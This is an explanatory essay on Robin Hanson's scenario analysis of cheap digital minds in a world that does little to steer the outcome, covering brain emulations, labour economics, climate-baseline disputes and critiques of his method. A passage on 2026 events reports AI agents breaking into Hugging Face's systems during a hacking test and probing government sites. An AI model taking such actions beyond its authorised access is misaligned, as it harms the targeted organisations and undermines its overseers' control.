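# Scenario analysis for transitions to machine intelligence: what happens if societies do little to steer the outcome

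## What a scenario analysis of machine intelligence is

Scenario analysis of machine intelligence is a way of forecasting what happens to a society once software can do people's mental work. The analyst assumes that such software exists and has become cheap, then works out the consequences with ordinary economics and social science. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has developed this approach furthest. He also assumes that nobody makes a large coordinated effort to direct the outcome, though firms still seek profit, workers seek wages and governments seek advantage over their rivals. The do-little baseline is the future one should expect under these assumptions.

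A scenario is a self-consistent description of a possible future, given stated assumptions. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener used the term more loosely, for a hypothetical sequence of events that leads plausibly to some situation. They denied that scenarios were predictive devices, and valued them for making analysts face details that abstract discussion lets them skip and for showing how economic, political and psychological factors act on one another. Hanson goes further and makes conditional predictions about what would follow if a particular technology arrived and became cheap. Whether the technology arrives does not determine whether such a prediction is correct.

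### Digital minds, copied or built

A digital mind is software that can do the mental work of a person. Engineers might copy one from a brain or build one as AI.

The copy is a brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em". It is a model of a particular human brain, made by scanning that brain and run on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer without writing it afresh. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, provided she knows the language it was written in. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each unit changes state in response to its neighbours, but they would not need to know how the brain thinks. They would then take a real brain apart, record the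 state and connections of every unit, and run a model of all the units together.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an emulation only if it matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. It calls a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's style but will most likely invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

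Emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest human sample is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. It has roughly 16,000 identified cells, and researchers have fully checked the reconstruction of 104 neurons.

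Software AI is a digital mind that people program or train instead of copying from a brain, and work on it is much further along than work on copying. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes systems that pass professional exams in law and medicine and outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. Modern AI architectures share terms such as "neurons" and "networks" with brain models but are fundamentally different from them, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

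The route to machine intelligence affects what evidence a forecaster can use. According to Hanson (2016) in *The Age of Em*, an em keeps the mental habits and style of the human whose brain was scanned, so what social scientists know about human workers, families and loyalties is some guide to ems. Software AI may not resemble humans in this way, so forecasting it has to rely on arguments that apply to any worker that is cheap to copy.

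### Four distinctions

In May 2015 Hanson asked the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI risk, to support three years of work on software AI. His proposal from George Mason University, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, makes four distinctions that help organize the subject.

A scenario analysis can cover the paths that lead to AI or the consequences once it has arrived. Hanson chose the consequences when he studied brain emulations, or ems. A partial or nearly working emulation has far less economic value than a complete one, so he expected the transition to ems to be jerky and hard to forecast. Software can be economically useful even when it is well below human level, so he thought that transition would be easier to predict and planned to cover the periods before and during it as well.

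Scenarios also differ in how many actors matter. In a unipolar scenario, a single actor or tight coalition dominates the outcome. In a multipolar one, many independent actors have influence and none controls the result. Hanson studies multipolar scenarios, and he describes economics as mainly devoted to predicting what happens in them. With one dominant actor, a forecast depends largely on what that actor wants, which supply and demand do little to predict. Hanson thinks the multipolar case likely partly because he is sceptical of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI capability that could put one project far ahead of everyone else. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2016) interviewed him about this scepticism.

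Scenarios also differ in which kind of AI reaches human level first. Hanson lists three: emulations of human brains, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a more dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. The last two are both software AI, but they call for different evidence. If AI grows by accumulation, the past costs and benefits of software are a reasonable guide to future ones, and Hanson proposed to begin by collecting the best available models of software cost and productivity. Those models might not be a useful guide after a breakthrough.

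Finally, positive analysis tries to predict what will happen, while normative analysis recommends which choices to make, so a forecaster who predicts very low wages is not necessarily endorsing them.

These choices allow 24 combinations. *The Age of Em* takes one of them, predicting the consequences of emulation in a world with many actors. In the 2015 proposal, Hanson replaced emulation with accumulated software and kept most of the other choices. A do-little analysis is always a prediction and in practice nearly always multipolar, but it can consider any kind of AI. The many independent states in a multipolar world could still sign a treaty on copying minds, so a do-little analysis has to assume further that they don't. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the outcome he predicts, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance, which is hard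 to manage.

Another funder, Open Philanthropy, funded the Hanson proposal in June 2016. *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) puts the total at $277,435, including a later supplement. Open Philanthropy's staff did not consider the scenario necessarily the most likely one, and their main worry was that it might turn out to have been foreseeably very unlikely. They funded the analysis because they wanted to see many scenarios worked through, which is a fair reason to fund it but not evidence that its premise is true.

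### Three exercises with one name

People use the word "scenario" for at least three kinds of exercise. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes one technology, cheap brain emulation, and works out what society would look like with it. In *AI 2027*, a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tells a single story with dates, its best guess at how superhuman AI arrives and what it does. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science describes five contrasting futures that officials can use to test their policies.

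These analyses make different kinds of claims, so they have to be judged in different ways. A reader can check Hanson's analysis by asking whether his conclusions follow from his premise. A story that gives dates can also be wrong about when events happen. The civil servants who wrote the five futures give no probabilities, say they are not making predictions, and expect the real future to combine elements of several. Like the do-little baseline, the five futures leave out any policy response by the UK government, though everyone else in them may still act.

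### The economics in plain words

Most of the economics in these analyses is first-year material. Hanson's 1994 article uses the running example of a contract lawyer who considers copying herself. A small law office with invented numbers is enough to introduce the economic terms.

Suppose one lawyer in the office drafts 10 contracts a week, two lawyers draft 18, three draft 24 and four draft 28. A worker's marginal product is the extra output from adding that worker while everything else stays the same. Here it is 10 contracts for the first lawyer, then 8, 6 and 4. It shrinks because the lawyers share one office and one set of equipment. If a contract sells for $100, the third lawyer brings in $600 a week and the fourth $400. An owner who must pay each lawyer $500 a week will hire three.

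Adding up that calculation over all employers gives the demand for lawyers, which is the number employers want to hire at each wage. Supply is the number of lawyers willing to work at each wage. A market is in equilibrium when nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. For lawyers, this happens at the wage where the number employers want to hire equals the number willing to work.

Now suppose many new lawyers arrive who would accept $350. The office hires a fourth, and all four earn $350, because anyone who held out for more would lose the job to a newcomer. Output has risen from 24 contracts to 28, while each lawyer's pay has dropped by $150. Hanson predicted this combination of falling wages and rising total wealth for uploads (his word for ems in 1994). An equilibrium is not necessarily fair or quick to arrive. Hanson noted that a labour market takes time to absorb new workers,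 since every job is a little different and people learn most of it from colleagues.

Capital is the stock of things people have made that help to produce other things, such as offices, computers and factories. A production function is the rule that connects inputs with output. Economists write it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. One common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

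where A stands for the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. Take α as one third. Doubling labour alone then raises output by 59 per cent and lowers the marginal product of each worker by 21 per cent. If capital doubles as well, output doubles and the marginal product returns to where it began. So the effect of extra workers on wages depends a good deal on whether capital can keep up with them. Digital minds make the bookkeeping awkward, because they do the work of labour but come out of a factory like capital.

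A machine is a complement to labour if it raises the value of a worker's time, and a substitute if it lowers it. A search tool that lets each lawyer draft twice as many good contracts is probably a complement. A program that drafts them unaided is a substitute, at least for lawyers who do nothing else. A line of machines can start as a complement and become a substitute as it improves. Hanson argued in 1994 that while computers fall short of human-level intelligence, people remain essential to production, so losing a large fraction of the labour would mean losing a large fraction of the output. Most people would then keep working, however rich they became. Having loyal human-level AIs, he wrote, would be more like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, with hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. The Government Office for Science lists whether AI will complement or substitute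 for labour by 2030 among the six uncertainties from which it built its scenarios.

### A short chronology

Planners began using scenarios in the 1950s, when Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) credits them with convincing the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable.

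In 1967 Kahn and Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser (2017) ranks among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Their article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) summarizes their method, which was to extend long-term trends into a "surprise-free" projection, describe a "standard world" to match it, and then work out variations. In the same volume, the chairman of the commission behind it lists ideas from the group's discussions. One was to take a major technological advance as given and chart how society adjusts, which is close to what Hanson would do decades later. The chairman also passed on a caution that consequences often affect their own causes.

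Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. *The Age of Em* followed in June 2016, and a revised edition with 18 per cent more text came out in June 2018.

The recent wave of scenarios began in the spring of 2025. *AI 2027* came out at the start of April, as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported, and in the same month the UK government released a first set of AI scenarios that its staff had developed in 2023. Over 2025 and 2026, economists published growth models in which machines take over a rising share of the work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) reviewed scenario analysis alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power. They advised planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates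 to optimise around. The UK government published its revised set of five scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026.

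## Why forecast the future that nobody steers

RAND's advice covered how planners should use forecasts, but not which future they should forecast first. Hanson would start with the future that arrives if nobody steers. He gave his reasons in 2014, when the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a funder of research in physics and cosmology, held an essay contest on how humanity should steer its future. His entry won a special commendation prize of $1,000, and its opening appears in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

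### The argument from weak coordination

Hanson compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast, murky river at night. That person should look for the rocks just ahead and the few places they could swim to, instead of wasting effort thinking about which river they would prefer.

Hanson argues that people's actions together make the future, but that people coordinate those actions badly, and worse over larger areas and longer times. There is no world government, and he expects none soon. Organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. Most people respond to their immediate circumstances and seldom act for the sake of the distant future. He also thinks today's world would be almost the same if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. He concludes that humanity will probably do little to steer the future, so its first priority is to see what is likely to happen "if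 we do absolutely nothing".

Hanson's argument depends most on the claim about ancestors, which is also the hardest to check. The claim is only about what people tried to do. The founders of religions and the writers of constitutions certainly changed the world their descendants live in, but Hanson can still hold that the distant results had little to do with anyone's intentions.

Worldwide coordination has worked at least once, when the World Health Organization's campaign wiped out smallpox by 1980. But nobody wanted to keep smallpox, and no country gave up an advantage over its rivals by getting rid of it. A limit on a profitable technology would be harder to agree on.

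Hanson's argument also depends on the premise that foreseeing outcomes is harder than choosing how to respond to them. He says a swimmer who sees a rock on the left knows to go right, but a lone swimmer has nobody to disagree with. If cheap digital minds lower wages and raise the return on capital, workers and investors could foresee the same outcome and want opposite responses.

Most of Hanson's advice based on the forecast suits people who can't coordinate. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that the em revolution could happen within five years once it began, so he advised people to prepare early and then wait. They should hold assets or insurance that would cover their needs, be ready to loosen regulation quickly so that em development can happen nearby, and consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation. A household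 can do most of this alone, and a single government can loosen its own regulation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he opposed large efforts on AI risk for the time being because people will know more later and money spent now has other uses.

### Four meanings of "do little"

Nobody can take "do absolutely nothing" literally, because digital minds arrive only if people build them. A forecaster who leaves out steering might mean any of four things:

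- Nobody acts. Engineers, firms and customers carry on, but no government, company or movement does anything about the consequences.
- Current policies continue. Today's laws stay in force and nobody adds to them.
- People respond as they usually do. There are lawsuits, strikes, licensing rules, bans in some countries, and safety work that firms pay for because their customers want it, but no large coordinated effort.
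- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated, so supply and demand give definite answers.

Hanson's premises about weak coordination support a forecast in which people respond as they usually do, but his forecasts also assume competitive, lightly regulated markets. The premises don't imply light regulation, since a national government can regulate its own markets without anyone else's agreement.

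In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) defended forecasting a future with little regulation. He said that economists predict this case best and that it is their "standard reference point" for discussing possible regulations. He was not claiming that there should be no regulation or that power would stay dispersed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson picks assumptions either because they are the most likely or because they are simple enough to support further analysis. He gives competitive markets with low regulation as an example, so it is unclear whether he thinks light regulation is likely or just convenient to analyze.

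How people would respond to such a world is a separate question. *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group's guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists responses to a "default low-regulation multipolar outcome" among its suggested research topics.

### An example: a limit on copying

If nobody acts, no rule will stop anyone from running more than, say, ten copies of the same digital mind, and owners will keep making copies as long as each new one earns more than it costs. A forecast that assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets comes out much the same. Hanson expects employers in that world to create ems (brain emulations) for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware.

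If current policies continue with no new rule, courts still have to apply existing law to ems. A court might award an em the minimum wage if it treated the em as a person, and then fewer copies would be worth making. If it treated the em as software, it would probably let whoever held the rights decide how many copies to make. The forecast therefore has two branches even if politicians do nothing.

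If people respond as they usually do, some countries will adopt the limit and others will refuse. Hanson points out in the 2012 talk that a digital worker can travel over a communication line, so a firm could run its eleventh copy abroad. How much this weakens the limit depends on how fast the economies that allow copying grow.

Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years and could double every month with digital workers. If the countries that refuse the limit started with 1 per cent of the world's output and doubled it every month, they would overtake all the others combined in about seven months. If they doubled it every five years while the rest kept to 15, overtaking would take about 50 years, long enough for the rest to try tariffs, sanctions or a treaty. Hanson said in the talk that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling, a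 claim that is much more convincing at the monthly rate than at the five-year rate.

### Replaying the twentieth century

Another contest entrant argued in the online discussion of Hanson's essay that if his argument is sound now, it should also have been sound in 1900. The entrant imagined starting again from 1900, with no asteroid strikes or alien invasions, and asked whether every plausible century would have ended in a world like that of 2000. That world had six billion people, cheap personal computers, cars that ran on fossil fuel, a timid space programme, and rising wealth alongside huge gaps between countries. It had also seen almost no use of nuclear weapons in war.

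Nobody can rerun history with different leaders, but some historical outcomes depended on far more people than others. Cheap computers and cars came from thousands of engineers and many millions of buyers, so a different president or general would probably have affected when they arrived more than whether they did. Only a handful of leaders decided whether to use nuclear weapons after 1945, and a different decision in one crisis could have produced a very different century.

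Korea comes close to a real replay of history under a different government. Two governments took over halves of a country that shared a language and a long history, and by 2000 average incomes in the South were many times those in the North. The choice of government mattered greatly to Koreans but hardly affected the size of the world's population or the spread of mobile phones worldwide, which fits Hanson's premise that control weakens with scale.

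The thought experiment also separates steering from luck. If the replayed centuries differ because leaders aimed at different things, then people can steer more than Hanson allows. They might also differ because of accidents, such as the wrong turn by Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver. In that case nobody is steering, but nobody can predict far ahead either, so Hanson's advice to look ahead is of little use. His argument works only if the future is hard to steer but still fairly predictable.

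### Whether AI has an unsteered baseline

Some critics doubt that there is an unsteered future of AI to predict. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses, partly because no past events are similar enough to base them on. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, raised a different objection in a comment on the essay.

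Sharpe noted that policymakers need a forecast without an intervention to know what difference it would make. This is simple for an asteroid, which stays on the same path unless someone tries to divert it. He thought climate change was nearly as simple, because people with no incentive to cut emissions have no reason to care about them, so ordinary business is fairly easy to tell apart from efforts against warming. AI exists only because people develop it, and the same companies also work on making it reliable and controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast in which AI becomes more capable and nobody makes it safer therefore describes a world that nobody expects. Sharpe concluded that AI has no well-defined baseline without mitigation.

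The objection is strong against a forecast in which nobody acts, but weaker against one in which people respond as they usually do, because that forecast already includes whatever safety measures firms find profitable. It also applies less to Hanson's conclusions about wages than to estimates of extinction, since his conclusions depend mainly on how cheap digital workers are to copy. But some of Sharpe's difficulty remains. When a company stops training a model for two weeks after an accident, a forecaster has to decide whether it is protecting its product or steering.

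### The dispute over "business as usual" in climate science

Climate is a harder case than Sharpe supposed, and climate scientists have argued for years about their own baseline. They disagree mainly over RCP8.5, a greenhouse-gas emissions pathway published in 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. RCP8.5 was a baseline, which climate researchers define as a scenario with no additional efforts against climate change. Many people called it "business as usual". Hausfather (2019) explained in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* that this label suggests a likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions.

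RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at around the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. Other baselines with no climate policy had far lower emissions, depending on the model and its assumptions about society. Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame confusion about its likelihood on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

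Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, had already urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Two years later, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said much the same, according to Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who writes for RealClimate, was content to drop the label but thought the change made little substantive difference.

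The label affects estimates of how much difference climate action has made. A new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C less than the average of the published baselines. Hausfather and colleagues think the smaller difference is easier to justify, though they stress that nobody knows what the true baseline was.

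Forecasters can't fully separate policy from ordinary technical progress. Solar power became cheap partly because the American government paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised installation in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily. A forecaster who wants to leave climate policy out of a scenario has to decide how much of the fall in solar prices to leave out too.

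Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who design the scenarios for the next IPCC report, now judge the old high-emission path implausible in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They offer scenarios ranging from very low to high emissions, assign no probabilities, and say that plausibility is a subjective judgement. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has long criticised how researchers used RCP8.5, says the new high scenario is exploratory and not a reference case.

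Readers could easily make the same mistake with Hanson's competitive, lightly regulated world. It is only one future with little steering. In milder ones, countries license copying, courts award ems a minimum wage, or firms limit copies to protect their reputations. Hausfather and colleagues could say where RCP8.5 fell in the range of baselines because energy modellers had published many others. Analysts of digital minds have no comparable set of scenarios, so nobody can say whether Hanson's is typical of unsteered futures or extreme.

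### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast is self-defeating when people believe it and act to prevent what it describes. Sharpe gives the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone was sure it would be diverted, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to divert it.

Suppose X is an outcome that people would try to prevent if they saw it coming. Let a be the chance of X if no large coordinated effort takes place, b the chance if one does, and p the chance that such an effort takes place. Then

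P(X) = (1 − p) × a + p × b

An outcome might have an 80 per cent chance if societies do little to steer, and a 20 per cent chance if they do steer. Its overall chance is then 74 per cent if the probability of steering is 10 per cent, and 44 per cent if that probability is 60 per cent. A do-little forecast gives only the 80 per cent figure. Hanson in effect claims that steering is unlikely, so that this figure is close to the overall chance. The forecast itself can make steering more likely, if enough people read it and take it seriously.

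RCP8.5 shows how hard it is to tell a self-defeating forecast from a mistaken one. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that its high emissions have become implausible because of the falling cost of renewables, recent trends in emissions, and the emergence of climate policy. Climate policy is the kind of response that a dire forecast might provoke. But RCP8.5 was an unlikely path from the start, and clean energy would have become cheaper to some extent anyway. When a forecast event fails to happen, people can tell whether the warning worked or was never needed only by estimating what would have happened without it.

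A gloomy forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Scientific American reported that some experts worried unreasonable climate scenarios would make the world's targets look less achievable than they are, and so weaken efforts to meet them. The organisers of the FQXi contest had a similar concern about prophecies of doom. Someone who reads that wages will fall whatever anyone does may decide that campaigning for a copying limit is pointless, which lowers p.

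Forecasting a future that nobody steers can be useful if forecasts lead people to make small changes, like the swimmer in Hanson's river image, who can't leave the river but can move a few metres to avoid a rock. There seems little point in making forecasts that can't change what people do, but if forecasts could change a great deal, the premise of little steering would be wrong.

### How much steering happened in 2025 and 2026

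The recent record gives some idea of how large p is. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is among the most ambitious attempts to regulate AI. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of them due that August, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the same law, legislators moved quickly against a harm that voters could already see, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

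The EU AI Act's existing rules may also miss new kinds of accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The Act has rules on reporting "serious incidents", but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, its drafters did not adapt the definition of that term when they added rules for AI models. Of the four kinds of harm in the definition, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the break-in.

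US President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what we would expect from Hanson's argument, since a company that stops alone takes all the losses while its rivals carry on. In June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the collective action he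 thought necessary, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models.

Companies did pause some training that summer, however. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

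These events count against a forecast in which nobody acts, and they fit poorly with one that assumes firms in competitive markets never hold back. They fit much better with a forecast in which people respond as they usually do. Each company decided for itself, mostly after something had gone wrong, and its rivals remained free to continue. As of early October 2026, no government had forced a general halt, and the leading companies had not agreed on one.

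This is evidence that p was small in 2026, but it may not stay small. Climate policy was also weak when researchers published RCP8.5, yet 15 years later climate policy had helped to make that path implausible. Whether steering could grow similarly for digital minds depends on how long the transition lasts. If it takes decades, governments can learn from each accident and tighten the rules. If the economy doubled every month, they would have time to do this after very few accidents.

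## Deriving a society from one new technology

Hanson derives the monthly doubling time in *The Age of Em* from a single assumption, that brain emulations are cheap. He draws a great many other conclusions from it, including some about em marriages, the cooling of buildings and the future of swearing. In the introduction, he calls his method simple and says he tries not to be creative or contrarian, except in asking an unusual question in unusual detail.

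### The procedure

Hanson's procedure comes down to six steps:

1. Assume that ems are cheap to make, and that people can copy them and run them at different speeds.
2. Keep most other things near their present state. Nobody in the scenario understands brains well enough to redesign one beyond a few tweaks, and software AI is less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.
3. Take one area of life and apply a theory that most specialists in it accept.
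4. Where the theory needs a fact or number that nobody knows, choose either the likeliest value or one simple enough to allow further analysis.
5. Check that the result fits those already reached, so that the scenario stays self-consistent.
6. Repeat with the next area. Hanson begins with physics and electrical engineering, moves on to economics and business, and ends with sociology and psychology.

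Hanson introduces the do-little baseline at step 4, where he chooses competitive, lightly regulated markets. He admits this breaks a taboo. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on the blog Bet On It, his George Mason colleague Bryan Caplan quotes him as assuming that "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable".

In a competitive market, a forecaster who finds a cheaper way of doing something can infer that somebody will adopt it and that rivals will have to follow. For example, Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of the working day and that end or retire when the day's work is over. An ordinary em who works 8 to 12 hours in every 24 also needs hardware for leisure and rest. A spur needs it only while working, which would explain Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. He concludes that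 spurs do most of the work. But a law against ending a copy could remove much of the saving, and the forecaster would then need to predict which countries would pass such laws.

### From a tenth of a second to a crowded city

Hanson gets from human reflexes to the shape of cities in a few steps. A person takes about 0.1 second to react to something. A "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed, reacts in 0.1 millisecond, and light travels 30 km in that time. In a conversation the signal has to go out and the reply has to come back, so two kilo-ems can be at most about 15 km apart if neither is to notice a delay. In general,

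d = c × t / (2 × s)

where d is the greatest distance, c is the speed of light (300,000 km per second), t is the human reaction time, and s is how many times faster than a human the em runs. At human speed the limit is 15,000 km, three quarters of the way to the other side of the Earth. At a million times human speed, which Hanson thinks possible, it is 15 metres.

Small changes to the inputs don't change the overall conclusion. People often take closer to 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see, which would double the distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the distance by about a third.

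The figure of 1,000 comes from a separate argument. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed. A fast em therefore costs no more per task than a slow one, and its speed can be chosen for other reasons. In an economy that doubles every month, a slow em's job would change before its career was over. At 1,000 times human speed, a career of 100 subjective years takes about five weeks. An em that ran much faster than that would have trouble talking to colleagues across the city.

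Hanson relies partly on social science to predict that most ems would live in a few tall, hot, very dense cities. People and firms gain by gathering in cities, and he assumes that ems would too. Congestion limits the size of human cities, but ems can meet in virtual reality without moving the computers they run on, so their cities can grow larger. Packed computers produce a lot of heat, so Hanson gives about half of a city's volume to pipes that bring in iced water and carry out nearly boiling water.

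| Link in the chain | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises in proportion to speed | Engineering |
| The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed | Economics, including the forecast of fast growth |
| Kilo-ems must be within 15 km to converse | Physics, given the human reaction time |
| Ems gain by gathering in cities, as people do | Social science |
| Less congestion lets cities grow larger | Social science |
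| Pipes can carry away the heat of a dense city | Physics and engineering |
| No government limits the size of the cities | The do-little baseline |

The 15 km limit is the most secure of these links, but it does not imply a city, since a dozen ems in one building would satisfy it. Hanson expects many ems to work in teams that mostly socialise internally, and firms could scatter such teams over thousands of small sites. Written messages can also travel much further. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back takes about 0.13 second. A kilo-em would experience this as a little over two minutes, which is too long a delay for conversation but hardly matters for e-mail.

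The size of em cities depends mainly on whether crowding still brings economic gains once minds run on computers. Caplan doubted that it would. He pointed out that telecommuting has had little effect so far, and asked whether virtual beings would lose most of their social reasons for living near one another. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that virtual reality makes a remote meeting almost as good as a real one, but only at short distances. He added that perhaps 20 per cent of ems do physical tasks and that all ems need hardware, which somebody has to maintain.

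The evidence Hanson cites for this link is thin. It includes a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres, as Baum (2017) notes in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*. Baum wrote that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but that this does not necessarily follow. Sharing power and cooling is a good reason to build a big data centre, whether or not the ems inside would benefit from having more neighbours.

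### Breadth before formal models

Hanson has spent many years building formal mathematical models, but he mostly did without them when he studied ems. In the 2015 proposal from George Mason University, he wrote that a broad qualitative search had been the most efficient way to find useful insights, and that formal models were "slow and narrow by comparison". He wanted to check first that he had not missed any important basic consideration, and he expected formal models to be important later.

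This let him make a great many claims. Caplan examined five pages of the book, and Hanson counted about 35 claims on them. At that rate, 300 pages would contain about 2,000, and an economist might need a whole paper to model just one.

This method often leaves the size of an effect unclear. A reader can change an assumption in a formula, such as the one for distance, and see how much the answer changes, but few of Hanson's social predictions allow this. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *The Age of Em* on his blog Bayesian Investor, wanted to know whether wages close to subsistence meant 1 per cent above it or 50 per cent. He thought Hanson hinted at 50, and that the difference mattered.

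Broad qualitative work can also miss how one part of a society affects another. Hanson tells readers they can skip around because his sections rarely depend much on earlier ones. One advantage is that a mistake about em religion won't spoil the chapter on cooling. But the em world is supposed to be one society, in which politics and growth affect each other. An economist who solves several equations together has to account for such mutual effects, while an author who writes mostly independent sections can overlook them and still produce a scenario with no obvious contradictions.

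Breadth also takes time away from the claims that matter most. McCluskey found it odd that Hanson gave the future of democracy less than twice as much space as the future of swearing. Caplan wished that Hanson had spent "vastly more time getting the foundations right", as Hanson had in a journal article on futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets guide government policy.

Hanson describes his conclusions as educated and often weak guesses. McCluskey judged Hanson better than most authors at admitting uncertainty, though he was often tempted to call Hanson overconfident.

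### Who gets copied

Caplan's main objection is that Hanson uses evidence about people in general to predict how ems will behave, even though employers in his scenario copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's detailed predictions would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

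In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked Caplan to compare him with tenured social scientists given the same task, judging them by how well they agreed with simple, standard academic theories. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that such theories were "not enough to even get started". He argued that everything depended on which people became ems, which no standard theory covered. If employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he thought at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

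Caplan expected slavery because humans would at first control which brains to copy, and most humans would not regard the copies as human. In another post on Bet On It, he argued that once moral and legal barriers are gone, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what the workers are capable of. Copying would remove that ignorance, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and then punish every later copy that falls short. He wrote in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile copies would be more profitable than defiant ones because an owner would not have to spend anything on frightening them into obedience.

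Hanson's first reply, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, argued that analogies can hold despite a good deal of variation. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and historians still use what they know of people today to understand those men. Hanson thought ems who were somewhat more submissive than modern workers would also be similar enough for such analogies to work.

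Hanson thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not robot-like and do not work out of fear of pain. Threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine, physical work. He had used dozens of articles on productivity for the book and found none claiming that docile workers or tortured slaves were the most productive in modern jobs, so he asked Caplan for citations. He also argued that slavery would bring little profit, because free ems would earn barely more than they cost to run.

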